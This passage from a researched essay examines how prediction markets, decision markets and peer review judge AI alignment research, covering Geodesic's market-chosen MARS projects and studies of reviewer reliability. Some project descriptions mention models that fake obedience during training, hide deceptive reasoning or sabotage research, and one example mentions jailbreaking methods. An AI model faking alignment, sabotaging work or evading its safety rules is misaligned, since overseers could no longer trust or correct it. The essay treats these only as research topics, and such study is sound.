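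Accuracy improved as trading rose from 100 to 10,000 mana, with most of the gain coming from the first 1,000. Tailcalled's four markets had between about 4,000 and 10,000 mana of trading by June 2026, which looks adequate by this standard. Some of LessWrong's markets had almost none. In Manifold's *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty*, which is about an earlier edition of Arb Research's catalogue, one trader had moved the price from 14% to 24% with 10 mana, 1% of the 1,000 that Manifold was giving new users.

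### Bets that pay only if AI goes well

Yudkowsky opened a market on a much larger question: if advanced AI has an okay outcome, what will be the reason? Traders choose between short descriptions of how that might happen, and the market can pay out only if it does. He defined "okay" as achieving at least 20% of the value the future could have had. When readers questioned the figure, he replied that it was arbitrary and personal.

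At one point, traders put about 22% of the probability on "other". A reader sorted the remaining options and found that traders had put about half of the rest on futures in which alignment turned out to be easy.

Even if those prices were accurate, a funder could easily misread them. Suppose the chance of an okay outcome is 20%, made up of 10 points from futures where alignment is easy, 2 points from futures where one agenda saves everyone, and 8 points from other causes. The correct prices are 50% for "alignment was easy" and 10% for the agenda. But more research makes no difference in futures where alignment is easy. If another $10 million would raise the agenda's contribution from 2 points to 3, the agenda may be the best thing to fund despite its low price.

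*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* questions whether markets can work when one outcome would kill the traders and put an end to money. This is a strong objection to a market on whether AI will cause extinction, because a trader who correctly bets on extinction can't collect the winnings. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's market, which needs accurate prices only for the futures where people survive.

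The wait is a bigger problem, because nobody knows when the market could settle. Play-money winnings would also matter little in a world that had just secured a fifth of all possible value. Traders have a better reason to buy explanations they expect to become popular and sell them a few months later than to hold shares until settlement. Prices would then mostly reflect guesses about what other traders will find convincing.

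### The cost of waiting

Even a four-year horizon discourages people from correcting a price. Suppose a Yes contract costs 40 cents, and a trader could earn 10% a year by betting on something else, which would turn each dollar into about $1.46 over four years. She would do better buying Yes at 40 cents only if she thinks the chance of Yes is above 59%, and better buying No at 60 cents only if she thinks the chance of Yes is below 12%. If every trader's estimate is between those figures, nobody has a reason to bet, and the price stays at 40 cents even if all of them think it is wrong. A platform could narrow the gap by paying interest on stakes or lending them back.

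Mana is also a weak incentive. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, written by a well-ranked user of the site, argues that Manifold has value mainly as "a weird form of social media". On the Natural Abstractions page, someone who had added a subsidy complained that the subsidy didn't seem to motivate anyone, and was tempted to push the price to one extreme to see whether anybody was paying attention. Forecasting an agenda properly could take days of reading difficult mathematics. Few people will do that for play money, and those who would may already be working on the agenda.

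### Scaling up a respected researcher's taste

A forum user later proposed using such markets to award grants, to address Yudkowsky's complaint that his method of recognising good research doesn't scale. Traders would bet on whether Yudkowsky, Nate Soares or Wentworth would approve of each proposal, and a fund would support the proposals with the highest market prices. The judges would then evaluate a random sample. Bets on those proposals would pay out, and traders would get their stakes back on the rest.

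The random sample is a good idea. If 200 proposals arrive and each takes ten hours to judge, judging them all would take 2,000 hours, but a sample of 20 would take only 200. Traders can't tell which proposals will be judged, so they have the same reason to be accurate about all of them, but they have much less reason to take part. A trader who expects to win 10 mana if a proposal is judged expects only 1 on average, because nine times out of ten she just gets her stake back. The proposer suggested making up for this by multiplying what traders can stake.

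In a similar test, Manifold ran markets on which entries would come first or second in the Cause Exploration Prizes, a contest for essays on new problems to fund. The entry with the highest price won first place, and another winner had the fourth-highest price. But nobody had bet that two other winners would succeed. A fund that relied on these prices would have missed those two, even though such contests are held largely to find overlooked ideas.

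Even perfect forecasts would reproduce the judges' mistakes. Suppose 50 of the 200 proposals are good, and the judges would approve 30 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones. Traders who predict every verdict correctly would lead the fund to the same 60 projects, half of which are bad. More traders or larger stakes would only make the forecasts match the verdicts more reliably. The market could smooth out random errors, such as a tired judge's harsh verdict, because traders can't foresee them and would base their forecasts on the judge's usual standards, but it would not remove any consistent prejudice.

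In the discussion, a critic doubted that a public market would add much information. He preferred grantmakers to make the forecasts themselves and practise on finished research, so they wouldn't have to wait a year for feedback. He also thought a lack of good projects was a bigger constraint than funders' failure to recognise them. The proposer answered that few people write proposals to suit Yudkowsky, Soares or Wentworth because no fund asks for such proposals, and that money would change this. It probably would, but some applicants would learn to imitate what the judges like, as they did when the Survival and Flourishing Fund rewarded large requests.

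A funder could learn more by running separate markets for judges who disagree. Leo Gao and Wentworth, for example, disagreed completely about scalable oversight. If each promised to judge its results in four years, the prices might imply a 70% chance that Gao would approve and a 5% chance that Wentworth would. Both prices could be accurate forecasts of the judges' verdicts, but the funder would still have to decide whose judgment to trust.

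## A prediction market that chose student research projects

In autumn 2025, Geodesic, a new AI safety group in Cambridge, used prediction market prices to choose which research projects it would run. Nobody had promised to act on the prices when tailcalled and Jacob Pfau opened markets on their own future opinions. Geodesic's projects were for the fourth round of Mentorship for Alignment Research Students (MARS), a programme in which the Cambridge AI Safety Hub pairs small teams of newcomers with mentors. *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) presented Geodesic's nine proposals and asked readers to bet on them on Manifold.

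Geodesic used a decision market, which is a set of prediction markets, with one market for each option, and the prices determine which option is chosen. The economist Robin Hanson proposed governing countries this way, an idea he called futarchy. Voters would decide what they want, and traders would predict which policies would achieve it. As far as Geodesic knew, nobody had publicly used such markets to choose concrete research projects, although Optimism, a blockchain network, had held a similar funding contest earlier that year.

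### Bets that count only if the project goes ahead

Suppose Geodesic has to choose between projects A and B, and wants whichever is more likely to lead to a paper:

1. It opens a market on whether A will lead to a paper if A goes ahead, and another on the same question about B.
2. Traders bet for two weeks. A's price ends at 70% and B's at 55%.
3. Geodesic chooses A.
4. Manifold cancels every trade in B's market and returns the stakes, because nobody will ever know whether B would have led to a paper.
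5. At the deadline, A's market settles as Yes or No, and the traders who were right collect their winnings.

Because of the fourth step, someone who buys A at 70 cents risks money only if A goes ahead. She should therefore estimate how likely A is to produce a paper if it goes ahead, which is what Geodesic needs to know.

Cancelling trades gives people less reason to trade. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (Bailey, 2025) gives the example of a trader who buys 100 shares in option A at 50 cents each and sells them at 75 cents, making €25. If the organiser then chooses B, the platform has to undo both trades and take back her profit, so it can't let her withdraw that money or bet it elsewhere until the decision.

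Bailey proposes a single market with four kinds of share, each of which pays €1 if a particular choice and result occur together. Suppose they trade at these prices:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| A goes ahead | 30 cents | 20 cents |
| B goes ahead | 10 cents | 40 cents |

Traders think A has a 30% chance of going ahead and succeeding and a 20% chance of going ahead and failing, which gives it a 50% chance of going ahead. Its chance of success if it goes ahead is therefore 30 ÷ 50, or 60%, compared with 10 ÷ 50, or 20%, for B. With this design, the platform never has to cancel a trade, so people can sell their positions at any time. Geodesic used the simpler design with cancellations.

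Cancellations also give traders less reason to correct a price, because they will often get their stakes back whether or not they were right. The proposal to have judges evaluate only a random sample of grants has the same problem. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from Manifold's newsletter, gives a similar reason for doubting that traders will correct markets of this kind.

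### Nine proposals and five outcomes

Geodesic sorted the proposals by mentor and promised to run the one with the best average price in each group:

- Cameron Tice offered three. "Goal Crystallisation" asked whether a model that fakes obedience during training keeps its original goals. The others were about whether the order of training stages makes a model more likely to hide deceptive reasoning, and whether training can stop a model from sabotaging research.
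- Puria Radmard and Shi Feng offered two, on whether language models have a real understanding of themselves or just recognise their own style, and on whether they can monitor their own internal probabilities.
- Lennie Wells offered four. One asked whether models can learn which tasks people oversee well and resist applying their training beyond those tasks. The others were a game for finding better ways to detect sabotage, a public dataset of safety research tasks, and an attempt to predict one language model's abilities with another.

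Traders therefore chose between similar proposals from the same mentors. They couldn't move a place from one mentor to another, even if they thought Tice's second-best proposal was better than any proposal in Wells's group.

Geodesic said that research has no single clear measure of success, so it asked traders about five outcomes for each proposal. Most of the time limits run from the start of the programme, which Geodesic gave as 1 December 2025:

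| Outcome | Latest date for a result |
|---|---|
| The team publishes a LessWrong post within six months, and it gains at least 50 upvotes in its first month | 1 July 2026 |
| The post gains at least 150 upvotes in its first month | 1 July 2026 |
| The team posts a paper on arXiv, a website for papers that may not have passed peer review, within nine months | 1 September 2026 |
| ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, accepts the paper within six months of its posting | 1 March 2027 |
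| The paper receives at least ten citations within a year of its posting | 1 September 2027 |

Manifold would cancel the bets on acceptance and citations if a project produced no paper in time, and the bets on 150 upvotes if its post didn't reach 50. So the price for citations meant the chance of ten citations if there was a paper, not the project's overall chance of getting them.

### How the less likely project could win

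Bailey, who was also trading on these markets, noticed that averaging these prices could favour the wrong project. He gave an example with three of the outcomes:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a paper | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of acceptance if there is a paper | 50% | 100% |
| Chance of ten citations if there is a paper | 50% | 100% |
| Total under Geodesic's rule | 180 | 220 |
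| Overall chance of acceptance | 40% | 20% |
| Overall chance of ten citations | 40% | 20% |

Option B wins with an average of 73 to A's 60, although A is more likely to achieve each outcome. Geodesic's rule counts B's low chance of producing a paper only once, even though B can't get accepted or cited without one. If the rule used the overall chance of each outcome, A would win by 160 to 60.

Geodesic confirmed that B would win and agreed that overall chances would probably make more sense. But it wanted people to be able to see which project was ahead at a glance or by doing a quick addition. It also thought such cases were unlikely, since a small team can fairly easily produce some kind of paper in nine months, while getting ten citations within a year is much harder.

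This reply deals with Bailey's extreme numbers, but the rule can also go wrong with ordinary ones. Suppose project C has a 90% chance of a paper and, if there is a paper, a 40% chance of acceptance and a 40% chance of citations. Project D's chances are 70%, 51% and 51%. D wins by 172 to 170, although C has a better overall chance of each outcome (90% against 70% for a paper, and 36% against 35.7% for both acceptance and citations). The error would matter only in close contests, but some contests between a mentor's own proposals may well have been close. Geodesic could have removed the error with three multiplications per project.

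### Does the price measure the effect of the choice?

In June 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued that decision markets have a "fundamental flaw". Their prices estimate how well things will go if an option wins. But winning, like attracting full funding, also gives information about the project, so the price can differ from the effect of choosing it.

A choice between two coins shows the difference. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. An organiser who wants heads will flip the coin with the higher price, and traders will learn which kind B is before the organiser decides. If B has two tails, its price will fall, the organiser will flip A, and Manifold will cancel all bets on B. A trader can therefore buy B today at almost any price below a dollar, since the bet counts only if B has two heads. But someone who had to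 choose a coin today should pick A, because B has only a 50% chance of heads.

Bailey opened a Manifold market on Dynomight's version of this puzzle, and traders soon pushed coin B's price to 90%, as the newsletter article reports. The article accepts that the price was misleading but argues that the flaw depends on unusual conditions, in which traders know the exact odds, decisive news about one option arrives before the decision, and the market price determines the choice.

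*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* makes a broader argument. It claims that traders will favour a policy whose adoption is a sign of underlying strength, even if the policy does harm. In research, the underlying strength might be the quality of the team. Suppose a team is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an ambitious project is a slightly worse choice than a modest one in either case:

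| Chance of success | Ambitious project | Modest project |
|---|---|---|
| Strong team | 70% | 75% |
| Weak team | 20% | 30% |

Traders have scattered hints about the team's quality, and they back the ambitious project when the hints are good. Suppose that 80% of teams are strong when the ambitious project wins, but only 20% are strong when the modest one wins. The correct prices are then:

- ambitious: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%
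- modest: 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 30% = 39%

Every price is an accurate forecast, but a funder who follows the prices will choose the ambitious project and lower the team's chance of success. According to *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, the bias is worst when people's estimates are noisy and widely spread, which is also when a funder would gain most from combining them.

### Choosing some projects at random

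A commenter on the forum version of the announcement asked whether Geodesic would choose some projects at random, as Dynomight recommends. Being picked by lottery gives no information about a project's team, so the project's results show what the project itself achieves.

An occasional lottery doesn't help much if bets still count when the market picks the project. In the example of the ambitious and modest projects, suppose that the funder draws lots 10% of the time and follows the market otherwise, and that each project is chosen half the time. The ambitious project has a 45% chance of success if a lottery picks it, but nine out of ten times it is chosen, it is chosen by the market. Its correct price therefore falls only from 60% to 58.5%, while the modest project's rises from 39% to about 40%.

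To get the right order, the funder would have to cancel all bets except those on projects picked by lottery. The prices would then be 45% for the ambitious project and 52.5% for the modest one. But each project would have only a 5% chance of being picked by lottery, so traders would get their stakes back 95% of the time and have little reason to study the proposals. The funder would also sometimes have to run a project that everyone thought was worse. With only three places to fill, a 10% chance of using a lottery for each would have left all three choices to the market about 73% of the time.

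Geodesic chose not to use a lottery. Its organisers argued that the options were all the same kind, that the market made the decision, and that the mentors also traded, as Hanson recommends.

All the proposals in a group had the same mentors, so learning that one of Tice's projects had beaten another would reveal little about Tice. The same design would be riskier for a fund choosing between unrelated teams, because a project could win partly by signalling that its team was strong.

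The other two reasons concern a different problem. If Geodesic's staff had chosen the projects, they might have used information that traders didn't have, and traders would have had to guess what the choice of a project implied. Letting prices decide, and letting mentors bet on what they know, reduces that guesswork. But traders can still expect news to arrive before the market closes, as in the coin example, and the newsletter article lists automatic decisions among the conditions that make the flaw possible.

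Mentors who trade can also influence which project is chosen, and may get their stakes back afterwards. Suppose A is at 55% and B at 50%, and a mentor would rather run B. She bets against A until its price falls to 45%. If nobody pushes it back up, B wins, and Manifold cancels her bets on A and returns her stake. Other traders can buy A if they think it is underpriced, but they will profit only if A wins. In the discussion of Bailey's post, an organiser of the MARS experiment said he was confident that the version with four kinds of share would be harder to manipulate, partly because manipulators couldn't get their stakes back this way. There is no evidence that any MARS mentor tried it.

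### The three winners

JasonB, one of the organisers, announced that traders had chosen one project from each of three groups: "Goal Crystallisation" (Tice's group), the project on whether models can monitor their own probabilities (Radmard and Feng's), and "Model organisms resisting generalisation", which is about tasks that people oversee well (Wells's). Manifold would cancel the bets on the other six projects.

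The announcement gives no closing prices, so it's unclear whether the winners were well ahead or whether Bailey's objection could have changed any results. It's also unclear how the markets on posts and papers settled after their deadlines in summer 2026. For any project that produced a paper in time, bets on acceptance could stay open until March 2027 and bets on citations until September 2027. MARS began another round in July 2026, too early for the organisers to use most of these results.

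"Goal Crystallisation" ended without a usable finding. In a 2026 post-mortem, a team member explained that they never got a model that really held the kind of goal they wanted to study, rather than one that had learned to imitate the behaviour. The team member also wrote that they had initially missed a paper that should have made them much more sceptical. That paper came out while they were preparing the proposal, so a trader who had read it could have bet against the project and warned Geodesic through the price. Without the closing prices, it's impossible to tell whether anyone did.

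If the team posted no paper by September, the market on whether they would post one should settle as No, but Manifold would cancel the bets on acceptance and citations. Someone who had wrongly bet that any paper from this project would be widely cited would lose nothing, and their prediction would never be tested, even though it could have helped the project win.

One failed project is weak evidence about how well the markets choose. Suppose a funder starts with a 50% credence that the markets choose projects with a 70% chance of success, and a 50% credence that they do no better than picking at random, which succeeds 50% of the time. After one failure, she should lower her credence that the markets beat random picking to 38%. If the other two projects succeed, she should raise it to 54%. It's unclear what those two projects have produced.

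Geodesic also never ran the six proposals that lost. Tice's other two might have produced good papers or failed for similar reasons, and we can't tell which from the winners' results. The mentors might even have chosen the same three projects without a market. Geodesic could easily have checked this by asking them to rank their proposals privately before trading began. If their rankings had matched the final prices, the traders would have added little, however well the projects turned out.

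In another Manifold experiment, traders used decision markets to play rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles and won 4–3. The newsletter article jokingly calls this a victory for futarchy but expresses doubt that it was a meaningful test. The result provides little more evidence, because someone who picked every move at random would have a 50% chance of winning such a match.

The group, now called Geodesic Research, doesn't mention markets in its 2026 account of how it chooses projects. It has narrowed its focus to preparing models to remain aligned through later training, and it looks for simple methods it can hand over to the leading AI companies. Advisers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic help shape its research directions. The narrower focus may be reason enough not to repeat the experiment, since nine proposals on unrelated topics would no longer suit the group.

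### Upvotes and citations as targets

One reader worried that if more people used LessWrong upvotes to judge research, authors might try to exploit the forum's voting system and customs, which would lower the quality of posts and create more work for moderators. The reader didn't think this one experiment was a problem, but hoped LessWrong wouldn't turn into a journal.

The organisers replied that they were using upvotes as a measure, not a target. Mentors and students would gain no more from a popular post than any other researcher would. Geodesic was only choosing between a few existing ideas, and it used several outcomes so that no single one would dominate. Traders who had bet on a high score might want to push it up, but those who had bet on a low score would want to push it down. Both forums' rules forbid such manipulation, and Geodesic would cancel a market if someone seriously and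 obviously manipulated its outcome.

This is convincing for a single round with play money, although mentors could gain mana if they held bets on their own projects. It is less convincing for a fund that used the same method every year, because applicants would soon learn which kinds of proposal traders expect to be popular and could write more of those without breaking any rule. The organisers agreed that research markets would need better measures if they became common.

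Even without manipulation, the outcomes are imperfect measures of the research's value. Upvotes in the first month show how readers react before anyone has had time to build on the work or find its mistakes. The published rules also don't exclude reports of failure. The "Goal Crystallisation" post-mortem was a LessWrong post, so it could count as a success if it appeared before the June deadline and gained 50 upvotes. That might be fair, since an honest account of a dead end can save other teams months of work, but a trader who correctly predicted that the research would fail could still lose the bet.

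Citations take longer to arrive and are harder to fake, but, like adoption, they depend partly on how many people work on the topic. Geodesic's market also counts a citation in a long list of related papers the same as one from a team that built its whole method on the work.

Conference acceptance adds expert review, but the six-month limit makes the result depend on when a team posts its paper. A team that posts in early June has usually just missed the NeurIPS deadline, and ICLR, the next of the three conferences, normally announces its decisions in January, more than seven months later. The market would then settle as No even if ICLR accepted the paper, but the same paper posted in late August could count as a success.

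## How these methods perform where the answer is known

Geodesic's experiment can't show much about how well its traders judged research, but researchers in other fields have tested similar judgments more thoroughly. They have sent the same paper to two committees, put different authors' names on the same manuscript, and bet on whether experiments would give the same result when repeated. None of these tests involved alignment agendas, so their relevance depends on how closely each task resembles judging an agenda.

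### Two committees read the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the conferences in Geodesic's markets, has tested its own reviewers twice. In 2014 it had two independent committees review about a tenth of its submissions. Cortes and Lawrence, the programme chairs who ran the test, report the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, or 26%.

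Before announcing the result, Cortes and Lawrence asked for predictions on SciCast, a science forecasting platform. The median prediction, about 30%, was nearly right. Many researchers were still surprised to hear that each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, which is the same result put another way.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field*, describe a repeat of the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 203 of them (23%), compared with the 35% expected if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. The team also worked out what would have happened if the conference had been stricter or more generous:

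| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Improvement on random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those picked for talks or special mention | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All but the weakest acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Those actually accepted | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Those, plus the strongest rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

At the strictest level, one committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. A funder who can afford only a few projects has to be similarly selective.

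The Long-Term Future Fund approved 30% of its applications in the year to March 2023. At that approval rate, reviewers as inconsistent as those at NeurIPS would reject roughly 46% of each other's choices, or about 120 of the fund's 263 grants. The fund's managers probably agree more often than that because they work together and read each other's assessments, but agreeing for those reasons doesn't make their choices better.

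Small panels can also be unanimous by chance. For 24 papers, everyone on one committee wanted to accept and everyone on the other wanted to reject. Agreement among the few people who rated an area in the IAPS survey may also be due to chance.

NeurIPS authors were far too optimistic about their papers' chances, even though someone who has spent a year on a project knows it better than any reviewer. The median author gave a paper a 70% chance of acceptance, when the true rate was about 26%. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed with each other about a third of the time. The mentors who traded on their own proposals in Geodesic's markets may also have been too optimistic.

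### Grant proposals and the top of the range

A grant proposal is closer to a research agenda than a conference paper is, because reviewers have to imagine the results. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) analysed reviews by 412 scientists of 48 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each proposal had about 26 reviewers instead of the usual three, so the researchers could estimate how reliable panels of different sizes would be.

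Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between proposals. It is 0 if a proposal's score depends entirely on who reviews it, and 1 if every panel would give it the same score. Forscher and colleagues estimated that the overall impact score, which matters most for funding, has a reliability of 0.2 with three reviewers and would need 12 reviewers to reach 0.5.

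A mock NIH review produced an even worse result. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) presents some of its findings, and the same team later reported no agreement among 43 reviewers who scored 25 applications. Other writers have since cited this as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) explains why that goes too far. NIH had funded all 25 applications, which puts them in roughly the top 18%. If proposals are about equally good, most of the differences between their scores come from the reviewers. Erosheva and colleagues analysed 2,076 NIH applications of every quality and found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for three. When they kept only the best-scoring two thirds, the estimate fell to zero. They selected these applications using the same scores whose reliability they were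 measuring, which exaggerates the fall, but the general point is sound.

It also helps explain why Forscher and colleagues got a result between the other two. NIH eventually funded all 48 of the proposals in their study, but half were early versions that it had initially turned down.

If a single reviewer has reliability r, the average of n reviewers has reliability nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r). The estimate of 0.2 for three reviewers implies about 0.08 for one. Starting from this figure and from the 0.34 of Erosheva and colleagues gives:

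| Reviewers | Reliability, mostly good proposals | Reliability, all proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

Many areas in the IAPS survey had only four raters. The middle column is probably the better guide to that survey, because its organisers built their list from published work and experts' suggestions, which left out areas that nobody takes seriously. It is probably also the better guide to most choices between well-known agendas. Experts could probably agree that some proposals are hopeless, but a funder choosing between interpretability and control needs them to tell two respectable options apart.

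High reliability doesn't show that reviewers are right, since a shared prejudice also raises it. In an example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that accept papers according to their number of references would agree perfectly but choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence add that if a field is going to make mistakes, inconsistent ones may be better, since a particular type of paper then has some chance of being accepted. This is a good argument for having several funders with different tastes, even if none is wiser than the others.

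### Agreement after a discussion

Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund meet several times before they finalise their curves, and Sempere's six researchers revised their estimates after talking for an hour. The mock NIH review shows that agreement reached through discussion can be misleading. Carnes and Pier measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them.

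Discussion led the members of each panel to agree, but the opinions of different panels were unrelated. Anyone who had watched only one panel would have seen agreement rise sharply and might have concluded that its members were getting closer to the truth. The applications were all good, so the panels had few flaws to find, and discussion might be more useful for catching a serious flaw in a weak application. Still, a funder who wants to know whether discussion has helped should run two groups separately and compare their conclusions. Sempere suggested a similar test for his own estimates.

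Choosing different reviewers may not reduce disagreement much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see whether disagreement was related to reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, the research area, or the type of application. Several of these factors were related to disagreement, but most effects were small.

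### Scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 reviewers' scores with the number of citations each submission had received seven years later. For the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. For 680 rejected papers that they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

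Some of this difference is another effect of looking only at the top of the range. If scores and citations both followed bell curves and had the same relationship throughout, a correlation of 0.22 among the lowest three quarters would imply one of about 0.15 among the top quarter. The actual correlation is lower by a little under two standard errors. So reviewers may well be worse at judging the best papers, but the evidence is weaker than the raw correlations suggest. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reaches a similar conclusion about grants, but it too considered only funded projects.

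The 2014 reviewers also said whether each paper could have a major impact. These answers had a correlation of 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers, so asking about impact predicted citations better than asking about quality. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel confident when a paper is clear, and that clear papers attract more citations. If the same applies to agendas, those that are easy to explain will do well in surveys and in later measures of success, whether or not they reduce the danger from AI.

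The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. One case is weak evidence about the average, but it matters to a funder who hopes that a few great successes will make up for many failures.

Reviewers also agree much more about weak applications than strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of cases for poorer applications, but only 33–35% for the best. More expert reviewers did no better. Part of the gap is due to chance, because if reviewers favor few applications, even two people scoring at random will agree on most rejections. Still, the gap suggests that a panel of specialists would be more useful for shortlisting agendas than for choosing the best one.

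### Famous authors

Informal reputation depends heavily on who is speaking, and an experiment directly shows how much a name can matter. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers the same economics paper, written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, his former student. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

Smith's name helped even before anyone had read the paper. According to *Pandora's Box*, which summarises the study, Huber's team invited about 3,300 researchers and 821 agreed to review. The share who agreed was 38.5% if the invitation mentioned Smith, 30.7% if it mentioned nobody, and 28.5% if it mentioned Inoua. To separate this effect from opinions of the paper itself, the team took people who had accepted an invitation with no name and randomly gave them one of the three versions:

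| Name on the paper | Reviewers who recommended rejection | Chance that none of three reviewers would |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 46% |
| None | 48% | 14% |
| Inoua | 65% | 4% |

The last column assumes that the three reviewers decide independently. If they do, a gap of 42 percentage points for one reviewer would make Smith's version more than ten times as likely as Inoua's to get through three reviews without a recommendation to reject.

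A reviewer who can't check every step might reasonably give weight to the author's name, since a Nobel laureate's papers are probably better than a beginner's on average. But a funder usually knows the applicant's record already. If she and three referees each allow for it, the same record influences her decision four times.

The experiment used one paper in one field, and few pairs of researchers differ as much in fame as Smith and Inoua. The effect might be smaller in alignment research, where reviewers often know the less famous applicants too. But recommenders such as Zvi may rely on names even more than Smith's reviewers did, because they usually judge work that nobody has done yet rather than a finished paper.

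Surveys such as AE Studio's have an advantage here because they ask about topics without naming people. But respondents can still associate a topic with a person, and someone asked about natural abstractions will probably think of Wentworth.

In the NIH reviews, reviewers agreed more about the quality of the investigator than about any other part of the proposal. Three reviewers had a reliability of about 0.3 on this criterion. Reaching 0.5 on a project's significance, the criterion closest to promise, would take 17 to 21 reviewers. Forscher and colleagues had replaced the investigators' names with invented ones, so reviewers weren't just recognising famous people. The team suggests that reviewers may have counted publications and past grants, which is easy to do consistently but doesn't show whether the next project is a good idea.

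### Unfamiliar ideas

The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary review undervalues unusual ideas, as AE Studio's argument for neglected approaches assumes. *Is novel research worth doing?* examined peer review at 49 journals and found that reviewers' recommendations had little to do with how novel a paper was. In physics journals, reviewers slightly preferred papers that added something unusual to familiar material. Papers that were more novel received somewhat more citations in their first year.

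Novelty may affect reviews of proposals differently from reviews of journal papers. In a 2016 experiment, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues had 142 medical researchers each score 15 short proposals, randomly assigned from a set of 150. The researchers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. This is compatible with the journal results, because readers can check their doubts about a finished paper against its data, which they can't do when a proposal offers only the claim that an idea might work. Authors may also avoid sending their strangest work to journals they expect to reject it.

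New agendas are more like proposals than papers, so they probably face the same penalty for novelty. But the low scores may be correct, since unusual projects may fail more often. To find out whether reviewers are too harsh, a funder would have to support some of the novel proposals that reviewers disliked and see how they turned out.

Boudreau's researchers also gave lower scores to proposals that were close to their own expertise. That goes against the worry that the IAPS specialists inflated the ratings of their own fields. They may instead have been harsher on them, because experts can see weaknesses that outsiders miss. But a specialist who gives her whole area a low rating may discourage donors from funding her own work, a risk that a medical researcher doesn't face when she criticises a proposal close to her own field.

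### Betting on whether a finding will replicate

Replication means repeating a published experiment to see whether its result holds up. It gives forecasters of research a clear answer within a year or two, which is rare. In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues reported on real-money prediction markets for 44 psychology findings that other scientists were about to replicate. Of the 41 replications finished in time, 16 succeeded. The market's final price was on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases, while a survey of the traders before they began betting was right in 58%.

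Predicting that every finding would fail to replicate would have been right 61% of the time. The market got only four more findings right than this rule did, and the survey did slightly worse than the rule. This is a harsh comparison, because nobody knew the failure rate in advance. But the average market price implied a 55% chance of replication, and only 39% of the findings replicated, so traders were too optimistic about their field as a whole.

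A later analysis by Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) combined four such projects, covering 103 findings. The markets were right 73% of the time. Prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.58 and average survey answers at 0.56, so the markets' advantage had almost disappeared. A funder who can't attract enough traders may therefore lose little by using a questionnaire instead, provided it asks for the probability of a definite event.

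In one of these projects, people could also bet on how large an effect would be. That market drew less trading and did much worse. Funders usually face this harder question, because they have to know how much good a project would do, not just whether it would do any.

Forecasters of replications also have cues that are easy to check. Gordon's team found that results with weaker statistical evidence were less likely to replicate, and the original paper reports how strong that evidence is. Forecasters judging embedded agency have no similar number to look up. The agenda's value depends on whether future AI systems will resemble the agents in the theory, whether developers will use the results, and how much time is left.

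People have a poor record on some of these questions. In the tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned, Metaculus forecasters underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on benchmarks. A shared mistake like this can change how agendas rank as well as their scores. Suppose a panel gives one agenda a 60% chance of having the ten years it needs to produce anything useful, and another a 95% chance of having the two years it needs. If the true chances are 30% and 85%, the slow agenda is worth half as much as the panel thought, and the fast one about a tenth less.

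Replication forecasters can also find out how accurate they are. It takes about 47 settled questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge who is right 70% of the time from one who is guessing, at the usual 5% significance level. A few replication projects can supply that many. Nobody could assemble 47 settled verdicts on the value of alignment agendas, and even then, judges who disagreed with the verdicts would have good reasons to dispute them.

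### Predicting which AI idea will work better

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) is a closer test because it uses AI research itself. It asks people and AI systems which of two ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its safety rules). The researchers took the ideas and results from conference papers, using 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. The test pairs were all published after the underlying language model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

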